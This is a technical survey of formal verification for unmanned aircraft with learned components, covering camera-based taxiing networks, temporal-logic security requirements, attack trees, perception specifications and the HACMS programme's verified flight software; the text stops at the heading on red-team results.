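# Formal verification of security requirements for unmanned aircraft with learned components

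## Unmanned aircraft, learned components and formal proof

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board, its ground station and the radio links between them. Many of these aircraft now carry learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of a system has a stated property, for instance that an aircraft never leaves the runway.

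Engineers have proved properties of operating systems, cryptographic protocols and drone control software, but learned components are harder to verify. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, attribute this to the size of the networks, which can have billions of parameters, to the lack of a precise statement of what they should do, and to their sensitivity to slight changes in the surroundings. Cameras add to the difficulty because the relation between an aircraft's position and the picture it takes there is hard to write down.

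### The parts of the system and where learning enters

Many unmanned aircraft divide the work between two computers. In aircraft that run PX4, an open-source autopilot, the flight controller reads the motion sensors, compass, barometer and satellite receiver and sends commands to the motors. The flight controller also holds the core flight and safety code, according to PX4's *Companion Computers*. A second machine, the companion or mission computer, handles heavier computing such as computer vision and usually runs Linux. A radio connects the aircraft to the ground station, which runs the operator's software. Messages from the ground usually reach the flight controller through the mission computer, which has more general-purpose software.

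Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, modelled a surveillance aircraft with this layout, following earlier work in the HACMS project on software for an unmanned military helicopter. Their threat-analysis tools identified the ground station and the mission planner (an older program running on Linux) as the main sources of attack.

Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, list mission planning, obstacle avoidance, and navigation and control as functions that can use learned components. They add that with no pilot on board to watch the surroundings, avoid traffic and handle emergencies, the software must perform every pilot function on which safety depends.

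Perception networks turn camera images into estimates of where the aircraft or an obstacle is. The most studied networks for collision avoidance are the ACAS Xu networks, which advise an aircraft how to turn away from another. Networks can also fly the aircraft directly. The experimental module described in PX4's *Neural Networks* takes 15 numbers describing position error, orientation, velocity and rotation, and outputs four motor commands, replacing the autopilot's entire control structure. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) reports training such controllers in a simulator and then flying them on a real aircraft.

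Planning is changing fastest. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from single-task networks toward large general-purpose models that interpret ordinary-language instructions and plan long missions. Formal proofs lag well behind. Mitra and colleagues judge that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify formally, and most of the proofs about flight concern much smaller networks.

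### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Research in this area repeatedly uses one test problem, in which an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway using only a camera. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance left or right of the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the line.

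The aircraft moves, the camera takes a new picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats. One equation describes it:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(h(s(t), x(t))))

Here s(t) is the true state of the aircraft at time t, in this case its cross-track and heading errors. The function h is the sensor, which produces a picture from s(t) and x(t), where x(t) is everything else that affects the picture, such as light, weather or an attacker's influence. The function u contains the perception network and the controller, and turns the picture into a steering command. The function f is the dynamics, the law of motion that gives the next state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses nearly the same equation, with an added term for disturbances to the motion itself.

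Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wrote out the dynamics and the steering law for a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. With p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, they are:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The speed v is 5 m/s, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m, and Δt is the length of a time step. In the steering law, p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. The controller uses the network's estimates of p and θ because it has no access to the true values.

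Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the line and points straight ahead. If the network estimates this offset and heading correctly, the controller steers by −1.48 degrees. With one-second steps, the aircraft turns about 1.5 degrees toward the line during the first step and moves about 13 cm closer during the second. If a shadow or an attacker instead causes the network to estimate that the aircraft is 2 m to the other side, the same control law steers 1.48 degrees the other way, and the aircraft turns away from the line. The next image is then taken with the aircraft pointing away from the line, and what happens next depends on the network's estimate from that image.

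Because of this feedback, there are two kinds of requirement. An open-loop property concerns one run of the network, for example that a small change to a picture changes the estimate by no more than half a metre. A closed-loop property concerns the aircraft over time, for example that it never leaves the runway. The aircraft can stay on the runway despite frequent network errors if they cancel, but modest errors in the same direction can carry it off. Simulations in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Components in Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) showed that flight performance depended on the vehicle's dynamics, the perception rate, the controller and the network.

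Different groups use networks of very different sizes for the taxiing task. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an unmanned aircraft's network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) shrank the picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels and trained a network with only 32 units of the kind that makes exact analysis slow, partly so that a solver could analyse it quickly. Katz and colleagues built their proofs on this reduced version of the task, which has 128 input numbers instead of 216,000. It is still in use, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on Katz and colleagues' taxiing network.

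### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that arises without an adversary, from faults, weather or bad design. Security concerns harm that an adversary causes on purpose.

Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 daylight runs of TaxiNet's first version, with random weather and starting positions up to 8 m from the runway centerline. The aircraft was required to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. One cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which crossed the picture on clear afternoons. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. Another cause was a crossing runway that hid the painted markings. The researchers traced the failures to the network by repeating the failed runs with the controller given the true position instead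 of the network's estimate, and every run then met the requirement. Retraining on more varied pictures cut the share of runs that left the runway to 3.9%, and to 0.6% in the best variant.

A security breach can cause the same kind of harm. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes a quadcopter whose flight control interface and encryption were secure, but whose camera ran off-the-shelf software that nobody had proved free of flaws. A red team (hackers who attack a system to test it) got in over an unprotected Wi-Fi link and reached the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software. A memory-protection flaw there gave them access to the drone's encryption keys. They overwrote the keys, disrupted the video and replaced the ground station with their own, which gave them control of the aircraft. A flaw in the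 camera software could therefore let an attacker crash the aircraft and hurt people on the ground.

The red team took over the radio link without having to deceive a neural network. On an aircraft that steers by camera, an intruder with the same access could also alter the pictures before they reach the network. The shadow and the altered picture both enter the loop equation through x. The shadow falls regardless of the network's weaknesses, but an attacker can study those weaknesses and alter the picture to exploit them. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, such as change each pixel by a small amount, paint marks on the ground or send false radio messages.

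### What a proof is about

A proof in this field concerns a model of the aircraft. Mitra and colleagues write the claim as System ⊨ P, meaning "the system satisfies P". For the taxiing aircraft, P could be that the cross-track error never exceeds a distance d. In terms of the loop equation, the aircraft must then stay within d of the line for every starting state in a given set and every value of x in a set X at every step. The claim contains no probabilities. If it holds, it holds whether x comes from the weather or from an attacker, provided that X contains every value the attacker can produce.

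The other assumptions carry as much weight. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three behind the usual proofs about machines that move: the system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, at least within some error; the designer knows how every vehicle involved makes its decisions; and the model of motion is accurate enough. They illustrate this with a car at position x that approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. The car can brake at rate b, accelerate at rate A and choose again at most ε seconds later. It may accelerate only if

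2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

In words, enough road must remain for the car to accelerate for the full interval and still stop in time. One can prove from this rule that the car never passes the sign, however long it drives and whatever choices it makes within the rule. But the proof takes m, the sign's position, as given. A real car has to find the sign with a camera, and the theorem does not cover the case where the camera misplaces it. Likewise, a proof of this kind for the taxiing aircraft would not cover errors in locating the centre line.

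The car proof is an example of theorem proving, in which a person or a program derives the property from axioms and a computer checks each step. Fulton and colleagues use KeYmaera X, a prover that handles programs together with the differential equations of motion. In model checking, a program examines all the states that a model can reach and reports a path to a violation if it finds one.

Both methods often use constraint solvers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove a property, an engineer searches for a violation with the solver. A result of "unsatisfiable" means the model has no violation, while "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property.

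A method is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Katz and colleagues' analysis of the taxiing aircraft is meant to be sound but not complete. It overestimates where the aircraft could go, so a result of "safe" holds for the model, but the analysis is inconclusive for some starting positions, mostly near the runway's edge with the nose pointing outward. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for airborne collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable.

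Proofs about large systems need to be built from proofs about their components. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do if certain assumptions about its surroundings are true. For example, the taxiing network's contract might guarantee an estimate within one metre of the truth, assuming daylight and a dry runway. The controller's contract might guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway, assuming the estimate is that accurate. Cofer and colleagues check that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that depend on it. They also warn that proofs about models have less value unless something ensures that the finished software keeps the model's properties. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) say in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series, that an assurance argument is useful only for the environment, assumptions and threat model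 it was made for.

### Why testing leaves the question open

Testing found TaxiNet's shadow problem and can be used on complete systems that are too large for proof. It cannot show that no errors remain, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the aviation software standard DO-178C acknowledges this limit. Enough well-chosen tests can support an estimate of how often accidental failures occur, but the estimate depends on conditions in service resembling those in the tests. An attacker has reason to choose conditions that the tests missed.

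Julian and colleagues showed that random simulations can miss failures that a solver finds. They ran 400 random simulations of their small taxiing network, under four kinds of cloud and with starts up to 5 m from the centre line. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the line and never more than about 1 m. They then allowed each pixel of the reduced picture to change by at most 0.035, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At each step a search program chose which way to shift the steering command, and a solver called Marabou found the pixel changes that would shift it the most. These changes drove the aircraft more than 10 m from the line and off the taxiway. When the researchers replaced the solver with 5,000 random changes per step and kept the most harmful one, which took about as much computing time, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the line.

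Pushing the steering the same way at every step was too weak at this limit. In the successful sequence, the search program turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, and the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. The same strategy failed from starting points that led the aircraft across a dash. A random test would have to combine the right place, order of turns and pixel changes to find this failure.

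In the experiment, Julian and colleagues added the changes to the 128-pixel picture inside the computer, so a real attacker would need access to the network's input, or a physical alteration of the taxiway with the same effect. When they lowered the limit to 0.027 and searched again, they found no failure. This does not prove that none exists, because the solver covers all permitted changes to one picture, but the search program tried only some sequences of pictures. A proof would have to cover every permitted change, at every step, to every picture the camera could take from any position the aircraft can reach, and no formula describes all those pictures.

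## Writing security and safety requirements as formal properties

Before a solver can check a requirement such as "the aircraft must resist attacks on its radio link", someone must supply a threat model and state what must remain true during the attack. *Security Analysis of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Nguyen, Dong and Roychoudhury, 2017) presents a procedure for turning published attacks into formulas for a model checker. The procedure works well for radio messages and flight modes but is much harder to apply to camera-based perception.

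### From known attacks to formulas

Nguyen and colleagues divided the system into the parts an attacker could reach: the aircraft, the ground station, the pilot, and the links to the ground station, air traffic control and navigation satellites. They collected known attacks on each part and broke them into 32 atomic attacks, which are single steps such as eavesdropping on a link or inserting a message. For each step, they recorded an identifier, its name and target, the security objective it threatens, any other steps that achieve the same goal, and the property that must still hold. For jamming, the objective is availability, and the property is that the aircraft and ground station can still communicate while an attacker tries to jam the link.

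A program arranges these records in an attack tree. The root stands for the whole system, the branches for its parts and the leaves for atomic attack steps. An OR node groups steps that are each enough alone, such as jamming and flooding, either of which cuts the link. An AND node groups steps that the attacker performs together. The program creates an AND node for every set of two or more nodes under the same part. With n nodes there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such sets, which is 4 for three nodes but 4,083 for twelve. The tree therefore covers every combination of the listed steps, but nothing outside the list. None of the 32 listed steps alters what a camera sees.

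Each atomic attack then becomes a short process in a modelling language. The model checker picks any one of the processes under an OR node, and runs those under an AND node side by side. It also runs the attack in parallel with a model of the aircraft and checks

(System ∥ Attack) ⊨ q

for every property q that belongs to the attack. If a property fails, the counterexample is a sequence of attack steps.

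Many of these properties are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens over a sequence of steps. LTL adds four operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- ○p means that p holds at the next step.
- □p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every step until then.

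As a case study, Nguyen and colleagues modelled Paparazzi, an open-source drone system, with MAVLink as the message format on its radio link. Every MAVLink message carries a number that identifies the drone. Two of the properties were, with the variables renamed,

□ ¬attackerKnowsID

□ (receivedWaypoint ≠ attackerWaypoint)

The modelled attacker reads a message, copies the drone's number, replaces the waypoint in a later message and sends it on. The check confirmed that the model was vulnerable to these well-known attacks, since MAVLink 1.0 neither encrypts nor authenticates messages. The model was simplified to three main components because the full Paparazzi system was too large to model. The researchers list several ciphers as possible remedies, including AES, a modern standard, and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount and is easy to break. A model that treats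 encrypted messages as unreadable would pass the check with either cipher.

The jamming property has a different problem, because no software can keep a radio link open against a strong enough jammer. A requirement that engineers can meet concerns what the aircraft does once the link is gone, for example returning to its launch point:

□ (linkLost → ◇ returning)

No flight of finite length can violate this formula, since the aircraft might always turn back later. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, recommend replacing such open-ended promises with deadlines, because a monitor can detect a missed deadline. With a limit of five steps, the requirement becomes

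□ (linkLost → ◇[0,5] returning)

An aircraft could still satisfy this by turning for home for one step and then resuming its mission. A stricter version requires it to continue until it lands or regains the link:

□ (linkLost → ◇[0,5] (returning U (landed ∨ linkRestored)))

The English requirement "return home if the link is lost" doesn't specify a deadline or what the aircraft should do if the link comes back. An engineer who writes it as a formula has to specify both. Tools can help with the translation. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* describes a NASA project that generates monitoring software from requirements written in structured English.

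### Building a controller from formulas

Model checking needs a finished design to examine. Reactive synthesis starts from the formulas and computes a controller that satisfies them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System*, applied it to drones. They described 13 threats, each with a requirement in English, a formula, an alarm and a countermeasure. For commands that bypass authorisation, the formula is

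□ (takeOff → (¬abnormalCommand U landed))

The aircraft could not guarantee this formula as a requirement, because the variable becomes true when an abnormal command arrives, and the aircraft cannot stop an attacker from transmitting one. Yang and colleagues instead use the formula as a monitor. A violation raises an alarm, and the aircraft refuses the command.

Synthesis treats control as a game between the aircraft and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings supply inputs, such as commands and sensor events, and the controller chooses an action. The engineer writes assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees for the aircraft, and the algorithm searches for a strategy that meets the guarantees for every sequence of inputs the assumptions allow. It outputs any strategy it finds as an automaton, a table of states and responses. If no such strategy exists, no controller can meet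 the specification.

For unrestricted LTL, the number of states in this computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Yang and colleagues therefore use a fragment called GR(1), which allows starting conditions, rules that link one step to the next, and goals of the form □◇p, meaning that p must happen again and again. The time to solve a GR(1) game grows with the cube of the number of states. However, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, GR(1) cannot express "until", an operator that appears in at least nine of their 13 threat formulas.

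Their worked example avoids it. A drone patrols five zones in order while a monitor watches for an attacker who deletes its waypoints. With the variables renamed, the rule for the monitor is

□ ((clearCommand ∧ armed ∧ autoMode ∧ newWaypoints ∧ inNoFlyZone) → ○ alarm)

Another rule makes the drone return to its launch point when the alarm sounds. In a simulation with the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, Yang and colleagues cleared the waypoints and steered the drone into a no-fly zone. The controller detected the attack and sent the drone back. They write that the method also works in other attack scenarios, but they give a result only for this one.

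The controller satisfied the formula even though the drone entered the no-fly zone, because entry is one of the conditions for the alarm. Keeping the drone out would take a different requirement, □¬inNoFlyZone, and a controller that acts before the drone reaches the boundary. The alarm rule also depends on the variable inNoFlyZone being correct. If an attacker forges the satellite signals the drone uses to compute its position, the variable can stay false inside the zone, which would prevent the alarm from sounding.

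Several of the formulas that Yang and colleagues print do not match the English beside them. One requirement is that the battery must not fall below 50% during flight, but its formula is

□ (takeOff → battery > 50%)

The list of variables defines takeOff as the arrival of the take-off command, so the formula checks the battery only at that moment. An aircraft could take off at 51% and fly until the battery is empty without violating the formula. Another requirement forbids risky behaviour in the five steps after a risky command. This calls for □[0,5] ¬riskyBehaviour, but the formula contains ◇[0,5] ¬riskyBehaviour, which holds if even one step is free of risky behaviour. A third requirement is that the ground station must not accept false video. Its formula describes the attack instead, because it requires that video arrive at every step and fail at least one of two checks.

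These mistakes are easy to make, and synthesis cannot detect them because the algorithm works only from the formula. A proof that the controller satisfies the formula would be correct but would not show how the battery behaves in flight.

### Requirements about geometry

Model checkers work best with variables that take only a few values, but rules about other traffic depend on positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many. Muñoz, Narkawicz and Dutle (2018), in *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, argue that the restricted logics suited to automatic analysis cannot express many of the requirements of unmanned aircraft. They recommend higher-order logic, which can define geometric concepts and prove statements about all positions, speeds and functions. Proofs in higher-order logic are less automated because a person usually has to guide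 them.

The right-of-way rules in US aviation law are a good test. When two aircraft converge, the one on the other's right has the right of way. If they approach "head-on, or nearly so", both must turn right, and an aircraft that is overtaking must give way. Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, in *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, translated these rules into definitions for PVS, a theorem prover. The regulation gives no formula for "converging", so they based one on how close the aircraft would come if both kept flying straight. For aircraft at positions s₀ and s₁ with different velocities v₀ and v₁, the time until they are closest is

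t = −((s₀ − s₁) · (v₀ − v₁)) / ‖v₀ − v₁‖²

and the distance between them at that time, the horizontal miss distance, is

‖(s₀ − s₁) + t(v₀ − v₁)‖

Suppose one aircraft flies north at 50 m/s, and another, 3,000 m ahead and 300 m to the east, flies south at the same speed. They will be closest after 30 seconds, when they pass 300 m apart. Aircraft count as converging only if each is ahead of the other and the miss distance is below a threshold. With a threshold of 500 m, this pair is head-on and both must turn right, but with 200 m neither has to do anything. Carreño and colleagues leave the threshold open because it depends on the type of operation.

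They proved that two aircraft can never both have the right of way, whatever their positions, speeds and thresholds. An earlier formalisation by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon also came with proofs of safety properties, yet it gave the right of way to the wrong aircraft in some encounters. It counted two aircraft as head-on only if their directions differed by exactly 180 degrees and each was directly in the other's path, so when two aircraft approached at 179 degrees, it gave one of them the right of way, although the regulation requires both to turn right. In some overtaking encounters, it gave the right of way to the faster aircraft behind.

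The earlier proofs used a definition that omitted the words "or nearly so". A theorem prover can find contradictions between definitions, but checking that a definition matches its intended meaning requires someone who knows that meaning, and Carreño and colleagues consulted aviation experts for their version. Their version also has gaps, because the regulation covers only pairs of aircraft and does not settle which has the right of way when one is stationary, such as a hovering drone.

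### Why perception is harder to specify

Engineers know how to define the quantities in the right-of-way rules. A perception network, however, has to find a runway or a person in an image, and nobody can define either in terms of pixels. The same runway produces very different pixel values at noon, at dusk and in rain, and a road may produce values similar to a runway's. In his talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, to write for any task in which a network imitates human perception. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a new logic for systems that work with learned representations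 because writing specifications for them is still an unsolved problem.

One way around pixels is to refer directly to objects in the world. Bensalem and colleagues do this for an automated parking system:

∀y ((pedestrian(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ X) → detected(y))

The requirement is that, for every pedestrian y within X metres, the network reports a pedestrian within a small distance ε of y's true position. They also formalise a weaker requirement, which allows the network to miss an object in at most one of every N frames. At 30 frames a second and N = 10, that would allow three misses a second if they were evenly spaced.

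Both formulas are precise, but y ranges over the people who are really there. In a simulator the software has their positions, and in a field test engineers can measure them. In flight nobody has this ground truth, and an aircraft with an independent and reliable way to obtain it would not need the network. Engineers can therefore use the formulas to grade a network on labelled test data, but an aircraft cannot evaluate them while flying. Yang and colleagues face the same difficulty with their requirement that, when a camera is blinded, the combined estimate from all sensors "shall not be wrong". Their formula represents this as a single true-or-false variable, and some other method has to determine its value.

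The set of scenes is also open-ended. To prove that a network always detects people, an engineer would have to specify the scenes in which it must do so. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) lists poor visibility, occlusion and glare among the causes of perception failures, and notes that the field lacks a unifying framework for identifying and categorising such causes. Engineers can narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Mitra and colleagues describe Scenic, a programming language that can define such a domain precisely as a distribution over scenes. Someone still has to choose what the domain includes, and an attacker can create conditions outside it. For example, an attacker could stick a strip of tape across the runway, which a domain defined by cloud cover and the angle of the sun would not account for.

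### What the substitutes leave out

Because nobody can write the full requirement for a perception network, researchers prove something related that they can write. The simplest substitute is an input-output rule. Seshia and colleagues give its general form as

∀x (P(x) → Q(x, f(x)))

where f is the network, P describes the inputs to which the rule applies and Q is what must be true of the output. Such rules suit networks whose inputs are physical quantities. For a network that flies the aircraft from 15 numbers, an engineer could require more thrust whenever the aircraft is level, motionless and below its target height. For a camera network, P would have to describe something like "all pictures taken 2 m to the left of the centre line", which is the description nobody can write. An engineer can instead specify a range for each pixel, but most pictures within those ranges are noise that no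 camera would produce, and many real pictures lie outside them.

Some rules compare images with each other instead of describing what they contain. For example, a network that decides whether an image contains a car should give the same answer if the car moves a little to one side. Seshia and colleagues call this semantic invariance and note that such properties depend on the application. The same rule would be wrong for a taxiing aircraft, because the network uses a sideways shift of the centre line in the image to detect that the aircraft has moved.

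Most work on attacks uses adversarial robustness, which compares a picture with slightly altered copies of it. In the formulation of Seshia and colleagues, a network f is robust at a picture x if

∀δ ((μ(δ) < β ∧ δ ∈ Δ) → f(x + δ) ∉ T(x))

Here δ is the change to the picture, μ(δ) is its size, often the largest change to any single pixel, and β is the limit on that size. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and T(x) is the set of outputs the attacker wants, for example every label except the correct one. For a network that estimates a position, the property might be

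|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ 0.5 m whenever no pixel changes by more than ε

The robustness formula needs no definition of a runway, and a solver can check it. It does not require the original estimate to be correct, so a network that places the aircraft on the centre line in every picture would satisfy it and still be useless. The formula also applies only to pictures close to x, so a proof for a thousand test pictures does not cover the next picture the camera takes.

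Seshia and colleagues also define global robustness, which requires the formula to hold for every x. For a network that assigns labels, this is too strong if x can be any array of pixels. A series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a clear runway into one of a blocked runway. If none of these changes may alter the label, both pictures must have the same label.

The limit β is a poor match for many real attacks. A shadow or a patch of paint changes some pixels a great deal and leaves the rest alone. Seshia warns in his talk that there is no uniform way to define the adversary, and asks whether the small changes that fool a network could occur in practice, and what happens when a large change in pixels leaves the meaning of the scene the same. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose semantic robustness, which measures similarity between scenes:

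∀s, s′ ((s ≈ s′ ∧ R(s) = x ∧ R(s′) = x′) → f(x) ≈ f(x′))

Here s and s′ are descriptions of scenes, such as the positions of vehicles and the condition of the road, and R is a renderer that turns a description into a picture. If the description includes the angle of the sun, a moving shadow counts as a small change even when it alters thousands of pixels. The property's weakness is that it covers only scenes that R can draw, and only as R draws them.

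None of these properties shows whether an error matters to the aircraft. Seshia recommends starting with a requirement for the whole system, because engineers can usually write one precisely even when they cannot specify the network. For the taxiing aircraft, with cross-track error p, it is

□ (|p| ≤ d)

In one example, a car with automatic emergency braking must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The formula for this requirement does not mention pictures or networks. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers replaced the vision network with a simpler function and identified situations in which a wrong detection would make a safe outcome unsafe. They then searched for errors of the real network in those situations. Some of the misclassified pictures were harmless, but one was a real hazard.

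A system-level requirement leaves out what the network itself has to do. An engineer who trains or replaces the network gets no target from □(|p| ≤ d), and a proof needs a model of everything between the runway and the wheels, including the camera. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on the network's inputs from system requirements in earlier work, but describe them as a guide to where counterexamples might be rather than a specification for the network. The formula can also be too weak on its own, since an aircraft that never leaves its parking position satisfies it. Boeing's requirement that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there avoids this:

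◇[0,10] □ (|p| ≤ 1.5)

Mitra and colleagues also state the taxiing requirement probabilistically, asking how likely |p| is to ever exceed d. Like an estimate from tests, this probability applies to accidental failures but not to an attacker who chooses the conditions.

A relation between the true state and the estimate connects the two levels. With s for the true state, ŝ for the network's estimate and r for the permitted squared error, Mitra and colleagues give the simple example

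(s − ŝ)² ≤ r

Setting r = 1 m² gives the network a clear target that can serve as its guarantee in an assume-guarantee contract. The tolerance can also vary with position, because an estimate that briefly puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line is acceptable when the aircraft is half a metre from that line but not when it is near the runway's edge.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a map from each true state to a set of estimates, with two requirements. First, the set must contain whatever the network returns, for all states in a given region and all conditions in a given set of environments. Second, the aircraft must remain safe whichever estimate in the set the network returns. Researchers usually construct such contracts from data.

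As Mitra and colleagues point out, the relation is not a property of the network's inputs and outputs, so a solver that examines the network alone cannot prove it. The relation also depends on the aircraft's true position, which the pixels do not contain. The aircraft cannot check the relation directly in flight either, because s is not available to it. If an attacker alters the runway or the picture in a way that the chosen environments do not include, the estimate can leave the permitted set even though the proof about the rest of the aircraft remains correct.

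## Proofs about conventional flight software, and red-team tests

The software around a perception network is easier to specify than the network itself. People wrote the operating system, radio code and flight controller as explicit instructions, and an engineer can state what each should do. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme applied formal methods to such software on two aircraft and had professional hackers attack the result. The aircraft were a small research quadcopter called the SMACCMcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter of about 2,100 kg that can fly with or without a pilot.

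*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which the attacker has no physical access to the aircraft but knows everything about it, including the source code. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many aircraft at once. It assumed that the hardware was correct.

### What the aircraft had to guarantee

In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues derive the security requirements from two assumptions. They assume that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, even one that destroys it, because designers should not limit what the operator of a military aircraft can do. They also assume that an attacker can always jam the radio link or flood the receiver with messages.

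Under these assumptions, the aircraft can still reject commands that lack authorisation, carry out authorised commands promptly while the link works, and follow a set procedure when the link fails. One of the requirements is that the aircraft executes only well-formed commands from the ground station. As a formula, for every command c, it is

□ (execute(c) → (wellFormed(c) ∧ fromGroundStation(c)))

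This restricts the form and origin of a command but not its content. An attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity can send commands that satisfy the formula, and Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that this attack has no straightforward defence.

### Four layers of assurance

The engineers first described each system in AADL, a language for modelling components, the connections between them and the timing of their tasks. The model defines each component's interface and leaves its code to be written separately. A tool called AGREE then checks assume-guarantee contracts with a model checker based on SMT solvers. In simplified form, it tries to prove

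(A ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → G

where A stands for the assumptions about the system's surroundings, C₁ to Cₙ for the contracts of its components, and G for what the whole system guarantees. The proof takes the component contracts as given. Engineers have to justify the contracts at the lowest level by other means, which can include ordinary testing.

The Little Bird uses a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a level of control. Level 3 allows a station to operate the camera, and level 4 allows it to navigate the aircraft. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of the project that built the aircraft's software, describes how the team used contracts for five components to prove several properties. One is that a navigation command reaches the software that handles flight commands only when the current level is 4.

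A second tool, Resolute, handles claims that are harder to express as contracts. To argue that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station, an engineer must show that the encryption algorithm is correct and that commands pass through the decryption component before the aircraft acts on them. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing connections through the AADL model. If an engineer changes the design, Resolute updates the argument.

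The components also had to be free of exploitable errors. Many attacks on programs written in C make the program write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data. Galois, a software company, created a language called Ivory that prevents these errors by leaving out the features that cause them. Ivory programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, use null pointers or request more memory while running, and every array has a fixed length. The compiler translates Ivory into C and adds checks for errors that the language cannot prevent, such as division by zero. The quadcopter's software contained about 2,500 of these checks, and the team had not yet proved that none of them could fail.

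Memory safety is a weaker property than correctness. Ivory keeps array positions within bounds by modular arithmetic, so a program that tries to read position 12 of a ten-entry array gets the entry at position 2. The program stays within its own memory but uses the wrong data. Rockwell Collins warns that this can cause errors that are hard to find.

To keep components apart, both mission computers used seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls access to memory and devices, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the computer. The seL4 proof, which the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checks, relates four descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it does, a detailed specification of how it does it, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. With B for the set of possible behaviours, the proof establishes

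B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(detailed specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

The kernel therefore never does anything that its abstract specification rules out. Further proofs show that it enforces its access rules, so a program in one partition can read or change another partition's memory, or send it data, only through channels the engineers have configured.

The last layer ensures that the finished software matches the model. A tool called Trusted Build uses the AADL model to generate the kernel's configuration and the code that connects the components. If the model has no connection between two components, the configuration gives them no channel. A permitted channel can still be dangerous because, in the simplest scheme, one component calls another and waits for a reply, so a hijacked component could freeze its caller by never answering. The team therefore added a small intermediary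 that stores messages between the two components, and a tool generated a proof that each intermediary's message queue works correctly.

### The red team's results

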